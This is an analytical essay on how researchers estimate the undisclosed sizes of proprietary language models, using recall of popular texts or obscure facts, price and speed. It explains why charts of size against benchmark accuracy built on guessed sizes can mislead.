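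A chart of size against accuracy that includes these models therefore relies on guesses. The sizes that Ziems and colleagues gave for OpenAI's models of 2022 and 2023 also relied on guesses. Even a moderate error can change the apparent benefit of size. Suppose a model scores 10 points higher than one a tenth of its size. The gain per tenfold increase in parameters would appear to be about 7 points if a researcher guessed three times the larger model's true size, and about 19 if the guess were a third of the true size.

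### Inferring size from popular texts

Nikolić's method uses texts that almost every large model has seen many times in training, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Larger models remember them better. The method has four steps:

1. **Test recall.** From each of 37 popular texts, take 100 random fragments at each of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words, and ask the model for the next word. After "be or not to be that is the", a model that remembers *Hamlet* should answer "question". Each fragment goes into five differently worded prompts, and one correct answer is enough.
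2. **Build an accuracy profile.** Record the accuracy for each text and length, and also how far it exceeds the model's accuracy on four obscure, recent texts. This gives 2 × 37 × 6 = 444 numbers per model.
3. **Reduce the profile to one index.** Principal component analysis condenses the 444 numbers into a single weighted sum, *z*, that best separates the models. This step doesn't use parameter counts, so *z* reflects size only if size is the main reason the profiles differ.
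4. **Fit a curve to models of known size.** For 19 dense open-weight models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, Nikolić obtained

*N* = 41.2 × e^(0.617*z*)

Here *N* is the number of parameters in billions. A tenfold increase in size corresponds to a rise of about 3.7 in *z*. The curve has an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the other 18, every prediction was between half and twice the true size.

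A separate test compares two models to infer which is larger. It averages the difference in their accuracy within each text and checks whether one model leads across the texts more consistently than chance would explain. When the test identified one of two dense models as larger, it was correct about 91% of the time.

The curve can't give the size of a mixture-of-experts model directly, so Nikolić calculates a lower bound. This is either half the curve's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the target beats in the pairwise test, whichever is higher. The bound was below the true total for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models tested, but it ranged from 11% to 86% of that total. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, had a bound of 111 billion.

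Nikolić argues that the curve's estimate can't exceed a mixture-of-experts model's total size, because each prediction uses only part of the model. But the estimate for one of the 16 models, WizardLM-2 8x22B, was 302 billion parameters, and the model has 176 billion. The lower bound for this model was valid only because the method halves the estimate, to 151 billion.

### What could mislead the method

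Several things can make a model look smaller than it is. For copyright reasons, a developer may filter books out of the training data or train the model to forget them. Heavy fine-tuning on code can weaken the model's memory of literature, and a safety filter may block it from continuing a text. These effects lower the size estimate, so a lower bound remains valid but becomes less informative.

Errors in the other direction are more serious. A model trained on the texts unusually often could reproduce them better than its size suggests. Distillation could have the same effect if a small model was trained on a larger one's predictions for these texts. It could also make reproduction worse if the training data was mostly newly generated text with few passages from the classics. Nikolić doesn't test distillation separately, but the 19 reference models include two sizes of Gemma 3, which Google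 tuned with distillation. The method estimated both sizes to within a factor of two, so distillation doesn't always cause large errors.

Nikolić compared which texts each model remembered best to check that the models had similar exposure to them. The rankings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.91 between pairs of models. This only partly supports the assumption of similar exposure, because a developer could remove half the copies of every book without changing the ranking.

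### Estimates for proprietary models

Li also infers size from recall, but uses obscure facts instead of popular texts. The table compares results for four models. Nikolić treats the curve's estimates only as a step towards the lower bounds.

| Model | Nikolić: lower bound | Nikolić: curve's estimate | Li: estimate | Li: 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433B | 866B | 1.6T | 0.5–5.1T |
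| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405B | 563B | 0.8T | 0.2–2.5T |
| GPT-5.4 | 111B | 163B | 1.1T | 0.3–3.4T |
| GPT-4.1 | 111B | 122B | 2.2T | 0.7–6.9T |

(Li's Claude estimates come from versions with reasoning switched on. Nikolić's method requires it to be off.)

The methods give different size estimates and also rank the models differently. GPT-4.1 has the highest estimate of the four by Li's method and the lowest by Nikolić's curve.

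Nikolić suggests that OpenAI has kept its models below a strict parameter ceiling, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have a lower bound of 111 billion parameters. But equal lower bounds are poor evidence of equal sizes. MiMo-V2-Pro has the same lower bound and a trillion parameters, so the three OpenAI models could differ greatly in size.

Li's estimates are uncertain for other reasons. The 90% range runs from about a third of each estimate to about three times it, and only a couple of the open models used for calibration have more than a trillion parameters. Li also counts refusals as missing knowledge. On one of the harder levels of the test, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 has an estimated 1.3 trillion parameters and Opus 4.8 only 236 billion. Li attributes the lower estimate to Opus 4.8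 refusing more often.

The scoring rule also makes a large difference. As Benjamin and Lawrence noted, GPT-5.5 had an estimated 9.7 trillion parameters in the first version of the study, a figure since revised to 4.7 trillion. In an online reply to their criticism, Li conceded that "no single point estimate is honest" and listed estimates for GPT-5.5 under different rules. With one penalty for wrong answers, the estimate was 7.8 trillion if a difficulty level's score could not fall below zero and 2.6 trillion if it could.

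Even a reliable estimate of a model's size from its test score would be a poor basis for a chart of size against accuracy, because the chart would mostly show how scores on one test relate to scores on another.

### Price and speed

Price and speed avoid that circularity, but they depend on much besides size. Li estimates that model sizes inferred from them are uncertain by a factor of two or more. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compared the prices of large open-weight models with their parameter counts. Price did not rise consistently with total parameters, and models with similar numbers of active parameters had different prices. Operating costs, spare capacity and a company's market position also affect what it charges. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* uses price more cautiously, as a measure of what a proprietary model costs to use.

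Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, estimate a model's size from its speed and the probabilities that some services report for output tokens. They first use the probabilities to estimate the model's width, then measure how long it takes to produce its first token for inputs of different lengths, which depends on both width and depth. For open models above 3 billion parameters, the average error in the parameter count was about 53%. The method needs over 200 billion tokens for models with billions of parameters, which would cost more than $200,000 per model at one dollar per million tokens.

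### The LALA benchmark

Foster and colleagues' benchmark shows how a few guessed sizes can create a correlation. It contains 236 open-ended questions about language and literature, written by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. In one, a speaker promises "a ton of backstory" and someone replies, "Drop the lore man". To get full credit, an answer must cover both possible meanings of the reply, "tell me" and "leave it out". Human experts graded answers from 17 models on a scale of 0 to 2, shown in the table as percentages.

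| Model | Total parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Undisclosed | 72.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Undisclosed | 64.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Undisclosed | 59.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671B | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671B | 40.5 |
| Ministral 3 14B Instruct | 14B | 34.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 Base | 671B | 2.7 |
| Ministral 3 14B Base | 14B | 2.5 |

(The table shows nine of the 17 models.)

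Foster and colleagues assigned sizes to the three proprietary models and found a correlation of 0.56 between size and mean score over all 17 models (p = 0.019). Among the 14 models with disclosed sizes, size had no statistically significant correlation with any measure of answer quality. They acknowledge that the overall pattern depends on the proprietary models and their assigned sizes.

A made-up example shows how three models can have so much influence. Suppose size and score are unrelated among 14 models. Now add three models whose scores are two standard deviations above average and whose guessed sizes are three standard deviations above average. The correlation over all 17 becomes about 0.5. If the guesses had put the same three models at average size, the correlation would be zero.

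The result for the 14 open models doesn't show that size has no effect either. With so few models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be significant at the 5% level. An observed correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.8.

Differences in training also hide any effect of size in this sample. Later training raised the score by 32 points for the 14-billion-parameter Ministral and by 38 for DeepSeek V3, without changing the size of either. Part of each gain may come from the base models' shorter output limits. DeepSeek V3 has 48 times as many parameters as Ministral Instruct but scored less than 6 points higher. Because the largest models in the sample include a base model, the correlation is a weak test of how size affects the scores of models with later training.

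Foster and colleagues emphasise that size had no significant association with the number of answers that earned partial credit. That number is a poor measure of ability. As a model improves, some wrong answers become partly right and some partly right answers become fully right, so the total can stay the same. Across all 17 models, the number of fully correct answers correlated with size at 0.70, though this also depends on the assigned sizes. The graders could see the models' names, which may have affected the scores.

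### Tiers of the same product

Companies often sell several versions of a model, such as GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and the full GPT-5. Their names and prices suggest which is larger, but not by how much. A gain in accuracy from one version to the next therefore can't be converted into points per tenfold increase in size.

*An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* tested all three GPT-5 tiers and open models with 270 million to 550 billion parameters on turning facts from a knowledge graph into sentences. A knowledge graph stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Austria", "language" and "Austrian German". The researchers fine-tuned T5 and T5Gemma 2 on this task and gave the other models three worked examples, with reasoning off or at its minimum.

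Scores rose with size in every open family, but the full GPT-5 scored only slightly higher than GPT-5 mini. The full model also cost more, so the researchers used GPT-5 mini for their main results. The table shows scores on WebNLG17, one of three test sets. Faithfulness is the average share of checks a text passed for false or unsupported statements, and coverage is the share of facts it included. Another language model judged both.

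| Model | Parameters | BLEU | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 Large, fine-tuned | 0.77B | 58.6 | 87.8 | 95.6 |
| T5Gemma 2 4B-4B, fine-tuned | 7B | 55.4 | 84.0 | 95.4 |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 30B | 52.9 | 94.3 | 98.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 53.7 | 97.4 | 99.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550B | 55.5 | 95.2 | 99.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | Undisclosed | 51.9 | 95.6 | 99.2 |

GPT-5 mini already included over 99% of the facts, so a better model could hardly improve on its coverage. The small gain from mini to the full model therefore probably reflects the task more than the value of size. BLEU scores have more room to improve, but they measure how closely the wording matches the reference answers. GPT-5 mini has the lowest BLEU score in the table, although it is tied for the highest coverage. T5 Large, the smallest model, has the highest BLEU score, probably because fine-tuning taught it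 the style of the references.

Comparisons between the open families are no clearer. Nemotron 3 Ultra has about 18 times as many parameters as Gemma 4 31B but was slightly less faithful to the facts. In a sample of 110 graphs, people found plausible but unsupported additions in 12 outputs from T5 Large and Nemotron, but the automatic judges used to score faithfulness caught only one of them. On another test set, DART, Nemotron and T5Gemma 2 have identical BLEU scores and error ranges, which suggests a copying mistake.

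Some tiers may not differ in size. Li found that GPT-5 Pro's accuracy on the obscure questions was only 1.2 percentage points higher than GPT-5's. On the hard questions that both got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 56% of the time, while independently trained models almost never do. The two probably share weights, with Pro using more computation on each answer. If so, charting Pro as a larger model would make a gain from longer reasoning look like an effect of size.

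### Successive releases

Comparing one release with the next is harder still, because the developer may have changed the training data, the reinforcement learning and the time the model spends reasoning, as well as its size. Any of these can raise scores. If proprietary models improve on GPQA Diamond as fast as the open models in Li's regression, about 2 points a month at a fixed size, a release six months after its predecessor would score about 12 points higher without any extra parameters.

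Recall of obscure facts should be less sensitive to better training, but it doesn't clearly show how model size has changed either. Without reasoning, GPT-5 scored 75.8% on Li's test, GPT-5.1 to 5.4 scored between 68% and 72%, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Li interprets GPT-5.5's higher score as evidence of a real increase in size. More training text about rare subjects or fewer refusals could also have contributed.

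Across 30 pairs of models with reasoning on and off, turning reasoning on changed the score on this test by between −11 and +17 points, with an average gain of 2.3. Reasoning doesn't change the knowledge stored in a model, so part of the score depends on how well the model retrieves that knowledge and how often it attempts an answer.

### Does larger pretraining still pay?

The best evidence that accuracy grows with model size comes from factual recall in open models, which rises steadily with size and has barely improved over time at a fixed size. Proprietary models seem to extend this trend. On the second-hardest level of Li's test, GPT-5.5 scored 69.5% with reasoning, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 46.4%. GPT-5.5's size is unknown, so the gap is not proof that size was the cause. The level also consists of questions that Kimi K2.5, an open model,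 failed and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a proprietary one, answered correctly, which may favour proprietary models.

The best counterevidence is that small models have quickly caught up on tests of reasoning and analysis. On LALA, Gemma 4 31B scored 11 points higher than DeepSeek V3, an older model with about 22 times as many parameters. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from improving the training than from adding parameters, especially if the model can look up rare facts with a search tool.

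These findings are compatible, because the same training might have made a larger model better still. Li argues that scores on reasoning tests have levelled off because the tests no longer measure the stored facts that size adds. The evidence that larger models store more facts is fairly strong, but it does not show how much they gain in reasoning. Measuring that gain in proprietary models would require scores from two models of different, known sizes with the same training.
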